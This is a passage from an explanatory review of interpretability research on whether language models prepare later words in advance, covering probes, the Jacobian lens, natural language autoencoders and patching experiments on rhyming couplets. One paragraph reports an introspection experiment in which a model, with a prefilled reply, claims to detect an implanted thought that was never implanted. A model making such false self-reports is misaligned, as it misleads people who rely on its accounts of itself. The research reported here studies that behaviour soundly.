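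The activations predicted event types better than the events' overall frequencies did, at least four events ahead in every model. But they beat both main text baselines only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, which has a maximum of 1. For later events, the probes might have used only what the story so far makes likely. Jung and colleagues note that an embedding may also miss information in the text, so even the advantage for the next event doesn't prove that the activations contain information that isn't in the text. Without the text baselines, these results would have looked like evidence of planning four or more events ahead.

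For exact words in ordinary text, decoding seems to work over a few tokens at most. GPT-J's states gave some information about the next four tokens, particularly where the model was confident, but the probes in *Where's the Plan?* did no better than word frequencies at eight tokens. Over longer distances, researchers have mostly recovered broad properties such as the topic. Decoding works at the commenter's distance of two or three tokens, but stock phrases also help a probe most in that range.

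A later word can be decoded from further away when the text constrains it, provided the model can work the word out in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, decoded up to eight tokens ahead while models wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. Accuracy fell with distance except in highly structured tasks. The researchers also trained probes to predict the final answer. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The list determines the answer before the model writes anything, but the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. Models also do no better than chance on this task when they have to answer without written reasoning, so their internal state probably didn't contain the answer before the count was complete.

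In path-finding, by contrast, information about distant tokens held up. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models*, this is probably because the list of connections in the prompt leaves little doubt about the last step. A rhyming couplet is somewhere in between, since its first line determines the rhyming sound but not the word.

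## Reading the candidate words a model holds before it writes them

The 2023 commenter expected several keywords to be active at once, all competing to come next. Most probes can't test this because researchers train each one to predict a single thing, such as which of four animals a story will mention. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods for turning an activation vector into words without choosing in advance what to look for. One produces a ranked list of tokens, and the other produces a short description in English.

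### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. It works fairly well in late layers but returns mostly noise in earlier ones, possibly because the model uses different directions there for the same word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference.

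Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer state at $t$. Attention also carries it to later positions, where it alters their final-layer states too. For a small enough change the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over all starting positions $t$, over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble training data:

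$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

This average then replaces all the layers that an activation has yet to pass through:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding. Every token gets a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

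Averaging a representation's effects over many texts separates the word it represents from how the model uses that word in one context. In a question about legs, a representation of "spider" might make the model more likely to write "8". Over a thousand unrelated texts, that effect should mostly average out, leaving the tendency to produce "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues hold the text fixed, so the lens leaves out effects that pass through the words in between. It also averages over all distances, so if "apple" ranks high, the lens doesn't show whether the word is likely to come next or thirty tokens later. They also tried versions that counted only the present prediction or only later ones, and report broadly similar results. If largely the same directions promote a word now and later, this would fit Rofin and colleagues' finding that features which predict distant words tend to act on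 the next token.

The researchers compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, chosen so that the model should work out a known word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked these words highest on all six. It did much better than the logit lens on rhyming poetry, where the researchers looked at the newline after the first line. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, recovered almost nothing there because it mostly predicted whitespace. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is an advantage when looking for words that come later.

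In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lists made little sense in roughly the first third of the network. Relevant concepts dominated them from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. The attention heads best suited to copying lens vectors to other positions were mostly in the first half of that middle range. This roughly agrees with Csordás and colleagues' results.

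### Words on the list that come later

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already on the lens list at the start of the second line. To test whether it mattered, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "light". If $V$ contains the lens vectors for the two words and $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, then

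$$h \leftarrow h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

where $c$ measures how much of each vector the activation contains and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Everything else in the activation stays the same. The model now wrote "morning" where it had written "coming", and ended the line with "light".

The change of "coming" to "morning" is interesting because it affects a word before the rhyme, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the activation at the start of the line. The researchers made the exchange at every token position, including those where the model produced "morning" and "light". "Morning light" is also a stock phrase, so a representation of "light" could promote "morning" by association.

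In an experiment on introspection, the gap between the activation and the word was longer. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They had implanted nothing, but when they made the response begin with a claim to have detected something, the thought the model was most likely to name was "elephant". That word had already been high on the lens list at a comma in the question. The researchers then added the vector for a different word, such as "lightning", to the activations in the question. In most trials the model named the added word, and only at the appropriate point in its response.

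Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads best suited to copying lens vectors reduced the rate of such reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. So an early activation can reach a later word through attention without making the model write that word too soon. But the prompt asks for such a report, and ordinary writing may work differently.

In seven other prompts, the user asked the model to think of something and not reveal it yet. The model's eventual answer was usually at or near the top of the lens list somewhere in the user's message, but typically not in the version of the model without chat training. Taking the best rank anywhere in a message makes a high rank more likely, but the researchers scored both versions the same way. The comparison suggests that chat training encourages models to prepare answers early. GPT-2 had no chat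 training, so a search for anticipatory neurons might work better in a chat model.

Some words on the list never appear in the output. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list when the model was partway through the word "crookedly". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The model evidently used "spider" as a step in its reasoning.

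A word's representation can help the model avoid that word. In 63 examples, the researchers gave the model a sentence that implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and they asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the middle band hardly affected the model when it had to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer when it had to name a different one. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to produce the word in either task. Early activity for a word therefore isn't enough to show that the model will write it, and a search for neurons that anticipate words would need to check how often the word follows. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often lens words matched the next token, but not how often they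 appeared later.

The lens also has only one vector per token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To cover longer words, the researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words from passages that stop just before each word. If $\mu_w$ is the average activation just before word $w$, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the vector is

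$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This version handles words of several tokens much better. But the passages all have a lead of 1, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the final answer too early.

### Applying the lens to single neurons

The same matrix can show which words a neuron promotes. Miller and Neo's congruence score compares a neuron's output weights directly with the token embeddings, as though no layers came in between. Passing the weights through the Jacobian lens first gives

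$$W_U\, J_\ell\, w^{\text{out}}_n$$

which estimates the neuron's average effect on every token's logit after the remaining layers have acted. It would therefore be a fairer way to rank neurons in the middle layers, where an anticipatory neuron is most likely to be. Using only later positions in the average would bring it closer still to the commenter's proposal. No published search seems to have done this.

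One of Gurnee and colleagues' measurements suggests that such a search would find few neurons dedicated to one word. They compared an MLP layer's response to lens vectors with its response to the output directions of single neurons in the layer before. In the middle of the network, the layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions. It responded no more strongly to single neurons' output directions than to random ones. The later layers seem tuned to directions that stand for words, and individual neurons' outputs mostly don't lie along those directions. Several neurons may have to act together to write a word into the residual stream in a form that later layers respond to strongly.

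### Descriptions in English

A ranked list can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train language models to describe an activation in sentences instead. One model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

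$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor is cut off at the layer the activation comes from. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that allow a better reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

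This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

They tried the method on the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the newline after the first line repeatedly referred to a rabbit, and one of its suggested endings was "For that is the habit of a rabbit". Since "habit" and "rabbit" both appear in that ending, it isn't evidence that the two words were competing.

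For a causal test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations, and the researchers used the difference $\Delta$ to steer the model:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

They did this only at the newline and in one layer. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

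This is better evidence than the "fight" exchange that an activation can affect a word several tokens later, because the change was confined to the newline. It is less convincing as evidence that the original activation contained a plan for "rabbit". A strong push towards "mouse" might change the ending even if the model had not yet selected one. Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the steering may have introduced a topic and broken the rhyme instead of replacing one rhyme with another.

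Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that explanations can make false claims about the text, though these tend to get the theme right and only the details wrong. For example, an explanation might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The couplet's explanation misquotes the first line as "Snatched the carrot and ate it quick", and it lists "rabbit" as the final token, although the model had not yet written that word.

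These errors make it hard to know whether "rabbit" came from the activation or from the verbaliser. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer the ending from an activation that encodes a carrot, a couplet and the sound of "grab it". A probe that learns to do the task raises the same problem, but the verbaliser is a much more powerful decoder. The Jacobian lens is less likely to add such guesses because it is a fixed linear map that was not trained to predict the answer.

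Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by giving an AI investigator one or the other and asking it to assess claims about a model's internal state, including four about this couplet. The investigator assessed those four claims about as well with lens lists as with explanations. But the researchers took the correct answers from the study of natural language autoencoders, so the agreement isn't an independent check on "rabbit".

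### Whether the words compete

At a typical position in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were active at above-chance levels, together accounting for at most 10% of the activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues counted them by rebuilding the activation from as few lens vectors as possible, stopping when adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. So several words are nearly always active at once, as the commenter expected and earlier work had suggested with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

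But many of those words can reflect a single idea. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which were among the top 25 on the lens list at each comma. After "shark", the lens list already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the 80 words all belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared on the lens list within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. Likewise, an early "apple" might only mean "some fruit". To show that the model intends to write "apple", researchers would have to show that it stands out from "pear" and "plum".

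New words can also displace old ones. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared from the candidate list after a single colour. They had stayed active for many tokens before that, so the drop came from the change of category rather than the passage of time. This may reflect competition between the words, but the animal words could also have kept their original strength and been outranked, because the candidate list has only 25 places.

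Two ideas don't always interfere with each other. In one experiment, the model was asked to copy a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals. When one topic was among the top ten words at a token, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. When the second task was a calculation instead, the two shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. Carrying out a calculation seems to exclude other content in a way that thinking about a second topic does not.

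The clearest all-or-nothing choice was between interpretations of a word the model was reading, rather than between words it might write. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it tended to settle near one country or the other, even when the blend was evenly balanced, as one would expect of competing candidates.

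Better evidence about unwritten alternatives comes from problems with more than one correct answer. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train small transformers to find a path between two nodes in a network of connections. Each problem has two correct paths and a decoy that shares no nodes with either. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that wrote one correct path also held information about the other.

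They couldn't estimate mutual information reliably from whole activation vectors, which are large and full of irrelevant detail, so they trained an autoencoder to compress a collection of internal states into one code from a fixed set. A separate autoencoder did the same for complete paths. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together to estimate how much information one code gives about the other. The table gives the information that the states before the answer carried about the unused correct path, divided by the information they carried about the decoy. Some of the models were trained to predict only the next token, and others were also trained to predict several later tokens.

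| Path length | Training | Unused path ÷ decoy | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, and at each length the more accurate model had the higher ratio. This suggests the models keep information about a correct answer they don't output. But they could do this by marking every node that lies on a route to the goal, without representing either path as a possible output. The ratio also doesn't show whether choosing one path suppressed the other.

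The same codes provided the study's measure of how far ahead a model prepares. For each later token, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the information shared by the states before the answer and the final-layer state that determines the token, and divided it by the largest value across the tokens compared:

$$\mathrm{nMI}_\tau = \frac{I(Z_{\text{prefix}};\, Z_{T+\tau})}{\max_n I(Z_{\text{prefix}};\, Z_{T+n})}$$

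Here $T$ is the length of the prompt and $\tau=0$ is the first token of the answer. On text from an artificial grammar, the value at $\tau=10$ was about a fifth of the value at $\tau=0$. On the shorter path-finding problems, the states before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. The researchers use mutual information only to compare distances within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. The prompt largely determines the path, so the early and late states could share information because both depend on the prompt.

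None of these experiments strengthens one candidate for a later word and checks whether its rivals weaken. Exchanging "fight" for "light" can't show whether one suppresses the other, because the researchers remove one word and add the other themselves. A direct test would add only "light" at the newline, then measure "fight" in later layers after allowing for any overlap between the two vectors. The evidence supports the commenter's expectation that several words are active together, but it doesn't yet support the idea that intended words suppress each other.

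### "Wernicke neurons" and human speech

The commenter's name for these neurons relies on an older view of Wernicke's area as the brain's center for meaning. Binder (2015), in *The Wernicke Area*, argues that the region mainly helps speakers retrieve the sounds of words, while understanding depends on a much wider network. On that account, Wernicke's area would help prepare a chosen word but wouldn't hold the speaker's intended meaning.

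The idea that keywords are held in advance until they are produced has more support. In competitive queuing models, which go back to work by Stephen Grossberg in the 1970s, the brain activates all the items in a planned sequence at once. It produces the most active item first, suppresses it, and then produces the next most active. Averbeck and colleagues reported activity of this kind in *Parallel Processing of Serial Movements in Prefrontal Cortex* (2002). Before monkeys began to draw a shape, patterns of activity for all its segments were present, with stronger patterns for the segments they would draw earlier.

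Single neurons in people also show preparation before speech. In *Single-Neuronal Elements of Speech Production in Humans*, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose activity reflected the sounds of a word before the speaker said it. These neurons responded to groups of speech sounds, so each could help prepare many words. This finding offers little support for the idea that a single neuron stands for one intended word.

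Competitive queuing also concerns words that the speaker intends to say in order, whereas possible rhymes are alternatives for a single position. A researcher could look for a queue in a language model by checking whether the order of words on the lens list predicts the order in which the model writes them, and whether each word becomes less active once written.

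## Intervening to see whether the later word depends on the activation

To learn what an activation contributes to a model's output, researchers have to change the activation and see what the model writes. Finding "rabbit" in the activations at a newline doesn't show whether the model uses it to write "rabbit" later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) even describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that becomes active just before "rabbit" and lowers the probability of that token.

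### The test and its comparisons

Suppose a unit has activation $z$ at the newline and writes to the residual stream along a direction $d$. A researcher can set the activation to a different value $c$ by changing the stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - z)\,d$$

For a neuron, $d$ is its output weights, and for a sparse feature it is the feature's direction. Setting $c$ to zero or below suppresses the unit. To inject another word, the researcher gives a positive $c$ to a unit that stands for that word. Patching replaces all of $h$ with the state from another prompt, so it works even if nobody has identified the right unit.

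The researcher makes the change at one position, lets the model write the rest of the line, and repeats this many times. The effect on a word $w$ is the difference in how often lines end with it:

$$E = \hat p_{\text{changed}}(w) - \hat p_{\text{unchanged}}(w)$$

A line may also end differently only because the change altered its beginning. To isolate the effect that passes through attention, the researcher can keep the original line fixed and measure the probability of $w$ in the last slot.

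Making the same change at other positions shows whether the effect is specific to the newline. This comparison somewhat favours the token directly before the target, because it has the shortest route to the output and almost any push towards a word will work best there. Steering random features, or adding random directions of the same size, shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have produced. Resampling without an intervention is also a useful baseline, because it shows how much the text varies by chance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering the rhyme features changed the second line no more than resampling did.

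Researchers also have to check that the lines still make sense. A large enough change to the activation will stop almost any model from writing "rabbit", and if the result is gibberish, the word's absence isn't evidence of a plan.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They traced the word "rabbit" at the end of the carrot couplet back to the features that had contributed to it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to combine information about rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

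An important part of the circuit was at the newline before the second line. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyme sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they instead injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Suppression removes something the model had computed on its own, so the switch to "habit" suggests that the model was using its representation of "rabbit". The injection result, like the "mouse" steering in Claude Opus 4.6, shows only that adding a word's feature at the newline can determine how the line ends.

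Lindsey and colleagues then steered at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting "green". Only steering at the newline changed the final word's probability. Suppression could do nothing at other positions because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline. Injecting "green" had no effect even directly before the last word, so the feature seems to represent the word without strongly promoting it as the next token. The feature also becomes active when the model reads "green" in other texts, even misspelt, so it isn't used only for planning.

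The researchers also injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem counts as one trial, the true rate could be from about 50 to 85%. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may sometimes determine the subject of the line rather than its last word.

The 70% doesn't measure how often Haiku planned a word on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they warn that the published cases are successes and capture only a small part of what the model does.

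Another limitation of the researchers' interventions is that they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features in those layers respond as the traced circuit predicts. Agreement in those layers doesn't independently confirm the circuit, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Storing the rhyme or looking back for it

A model could write the same couplet without using anything stored at the newline. The first line is still available to attention, so when the model reaches the last word of the second line, it could attend to "grab it", recover the sound, and choose a word that rhymes and fits the sentence. A probe might still find an unused copy of the sound at the newline.

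Patching can distinguish these two strategies. For example, a researcher can run the model on the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" but replace the state at the newline with the one from the same line ending in "fear", leaving the state at "fright" unchanged. The model should then rhyme with "fear" if it relies on the newline, but still with "fright" if it looks back at that word.

The effect of replacing the state at "fright" also depends on the layer. A replacement in an early layer also changes whatever the newline later copies from that word. By a late layer, the newline has already copied the original sound, so the replacement affects only attention heads that still read from "fright" directly. If a late replacement switches the rhyme, the model is probably looking back at "fright" to choose the rhyming word.

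In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tried this on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a single state, and tested them on another 200. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. At that distance, their probes on ordinary text did only about as well as guessing from word frequencies, but the probes at the newline in couplets did far better.

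They compared those probes with probes at the next position, the first token of the second line, to see whether the information was concentrated at the newline. In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage grew from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 points with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models. By this measure, all three large models appear to plan at the newline.

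For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines per pair at each layer. The prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a patch couldn't succeed just by changing how the line began.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in early layers but much less well from around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Patching the newline was most effective at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the other prompt's rhyme. This figure is uncertain because there were so few pairs. Its 95% confidence interval is 48 to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%. Ma and Rui call the shift from the rhyme word to the newline a handoff. After it, the newline is a planning site, meaning a position and layer where changing the activation redirects a later word.

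None of the other models had a handoff. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers replaced the state in every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
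| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word remained effective even in deep layers, where the newline should already have had its own copy of the original sound. Probes could read that copy, but the models evidently made little use of it. Llama is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't explain why Gemma shows the handoff. The handoff may not be unique to Gemma-3-27B, though, as Maar and colleagues also report steering at the newline in Gemma2 9B.

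The late effect in Llama is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that later positions in the same model make little use of what the second half of its layers computes. A patch replaces the entire running sum at a position, including what early layers added, which late heads can still read.

Ma and Rui checked that the rhyme word's effect didn't come only from disturbing the model. Replacing its state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme. They also repeated the comparison, steering with the average difference between prompts that ended in two different sounds. The pattern was the same in the three largest models, and in Gemma, steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 switched 85 to 95% of lines.

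It is less clear what the state at the rhyme word contains in the other models. Patching that state replaces the sound of "fright", but it would also replace any choice of "night" that the model had already stored there. Ma and Rui describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word. By their account, Maar and colleagues' results put the planning site at that token in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters. The same patching results fit both descriptions.

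A better test would use two first lines that end with the same word but lead to different rhymes, perhaps one about carrots that leads to "rabbit" and one about routines that leads to "habit". Patching the activation at the last word from one line into the other would then leave the sound unchanged. A switch from "rabbit" to "habit" would have to come from something else in the activation, although this could be the topic rather than a chosen word.

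The activation at the newline in Gemma-3-27B may also encode only a sound, since Ma and Rui counted any line that rhymed with the other prompt's last word as a success. The experiments on Haiku are better evidence that the activation encodes a particular word, because "green" had nothing to do with the rhyme.

### The heads that carry the rhyme

To find out how the rhyme gets to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui patched attention heads at the newline one at a time, in layers 27 to 45. No single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by their attention from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads, in layers 28 and 30, put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word. Patching these three together did almost nothing, but patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines.

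The researchers also ran a stricter test of the route from the rhyme word through these heads. They replaced only the rhyme word's state in the original prompt and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine tenths of the rate from replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Using random sets of heads never switched the rhyme. The nine-tenths figure is a rough estimate because the test used only five prompt pairs.

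Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma uses this information when it writes normally or only responds to it when someone has altered it. The rhyme word's influence drops after layer 30, which suggests that Gemma does use the information normally. If the model were still getting the sound from the rhyme word after that layer, replacing that word's state should have kept changing the rhyme.

When they patched MLP outputs at the newline in the same way, the rhyme never switched. This is discouraging for finding anticipatory neurons, because a model's neurons are in its MLPs, but it doesn't rule such neurons out. Neurons at the rhyme word could help compute the sound that the attention heads copy. Neurons at the newline could turn that sound into candidate words, and counting rhymes wouldn't detect this. In Haiku, the "rabbit" features do come from the MLPs, since the transcoder learns to reproduce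 MLP outputs.

### An effect directly before the word

A sharp peak in a position sweep can look like planning even if the effect is only on the next word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the sweep in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is the paper's term for an early commitment that later layers don't correct. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one of them, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around".

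Intervening at nearly every position in the Gemma prompt left the probability of "around" at about 5 in 100 million, but intervening at the last token raised it to 46%. In a similar sweep in Llama, intervening at the last token raised the probability of "that" to 78%.

The paper originally presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku, but a July 2026 revision corrects that claim. Haiku's peak was at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme. In the open models, the peak was immediately before the target word, and steering at the newline had no effect. The lead was therefore one token, as for an ordinary next-word neuron, so the sweep isn't evidence that either open model prepares a rhyme several tokens ahead.

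Even the location of the peak was mostly generic. In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected random features at each position and measured how much each one promoted its own top token. The effect was greatest at the last position for all ten random features in Gemma and nine of ten in Llama. Only the size of the peak was specific to the deliberately chosen features, since the random ones never raised the probability of their own top token above 0.3%.

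### Reading the activations at the wrong point

The July revision also corrects an error in how Jacopin had detected active features. The transcoder had learned to compute its features from the residual stream before each layer's MLP, but Jacopin's analysis gave it the stream after the MLP had added its output. With this incorrect input, three rhyme features appeared to be active at Gemma's last prompt token, with activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the correct input, all three activations were exactly zero.

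The steering results did not reveal the mistake, because steering uses only the directions that features write to, not the part of the transcoder that detects them. Jacopin found the error by checking how well the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output. The cosine similarity in layer 25 was 0.945 with the correct input, but with the wrong input the transcoder did worse than always guessing zero. Anyone recording features for a lagged search could run this check before starting.

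The correction also changes what the steering experiment tested. If a feature's activation $z$ is already zero, setting it to $-s$ only adds $-s\,d$ to the stream, which pushes the model away from words ending in "-out" whether or not it was preparing one. In Haiku, the researchers suppressed features that were active at the newline, whereas the features in Jacopin's models were already inactive at the position where the steering worked. The result therefore can't show that the model was using a plan of its own.

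### Giving a small model a whole line to write

A prompt that stops directly before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, steered at the newline, and let the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma, "around" was the first word of 703 of 720 lines with steering and of none without it. But the effect didn't last to the end of the line. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still had the original rhyme. When Jacopin held an unsteered line fixed and measured the probability that the injected word would come last, steering at the newline barely changed it.

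The result depended on how successes were counted. Jacopin had decided in advance to count lines whose last word rhymed with "around", and steering seemed to increase these slightly, from 21 to 38 of 720. But this count included lines that opened with "around" and repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, there were 20 successes without steering and 4 with it. Jacopin made this second count after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than a comparison chosen in advance, but it removes any reason to read the increase as evidence of planning.

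The steering didn't break the model. The share of lines that repeated a word three or more times rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The sample was also large enough to make the negative result informative. It would have detected a success rate of about 6% in this model, far below the 70% in Haiku. An earlier version, with 20 lines per condition, couldn't have distinguished a rate near zero from anything below 40%.

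These tests still depended on choosing the right features. Jacopin had selected features whose directions matched particular words, which favours those that promote a word immediately. A plan could depend on other features, including ones the transcoder had not learned. To avoid this problem, Jacopin patched the newline's whole state at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, between poems that differed only in the last word of the third line.

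With the patch, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. The experiment would have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two newline states differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline contained some information about the word before it, but transferring that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models, and with Nainani and colleagues, who had classed Gemma-2-2B's handling of the carrot couplet as improvisation. The result doesn't show where the model gets the sound, because Jacopin didn't patch the rhyme word for comparison. Gemma-2-2B also rhymed in only 20 to 42% of lines on prompts of this kind, so there may have been few plans to find.

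Jacopin now describes the newline site as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted. The models are presumably far smaller than Haiku, and planning may require a larger model. Haiku's weights and transcoder are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiment. Patching needs only an open model, so Jacopin proposes using patching to look for the smallest model in which the newline determines the rhyme.

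## Checking whether the words in between were chosen to fit

If a change to an activation at the newline produces a new rhyme, the model has planned forward. For backward planning, the activation must also have influenced the words in between, and those words must lead up to the rhyme. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this in open models, and their summaries seem to contradict each other. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, "even large models seldom plan far ahead", while Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

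### Why a well-made line proves little

Most lines fit their last word whether or not the model planned that word, because a model picks each word to follow the ones before. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". It may have chosen "enduring every" to prepare for "trick", or it may have selected a rhyme only after writing those words.

When an intervention changes the words in between, the researcher also has to show that the new words favour the new ending more than the old words did. The change alone isn't enough, since sampling the line a second time will change the words too. Words differ in how strongly they favour a particular ending. Hundreds of nouns can follow "the", but few words besides "dream" often follow "recurring".

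Grammar makes the test easier. The word before "accountant" has to be "an", so there is a right answer to check.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence is a worked example, without which the models tended to write something other than an article. For each article, they measured recall, the share of prompts needing that article where it was the model's top prediction.

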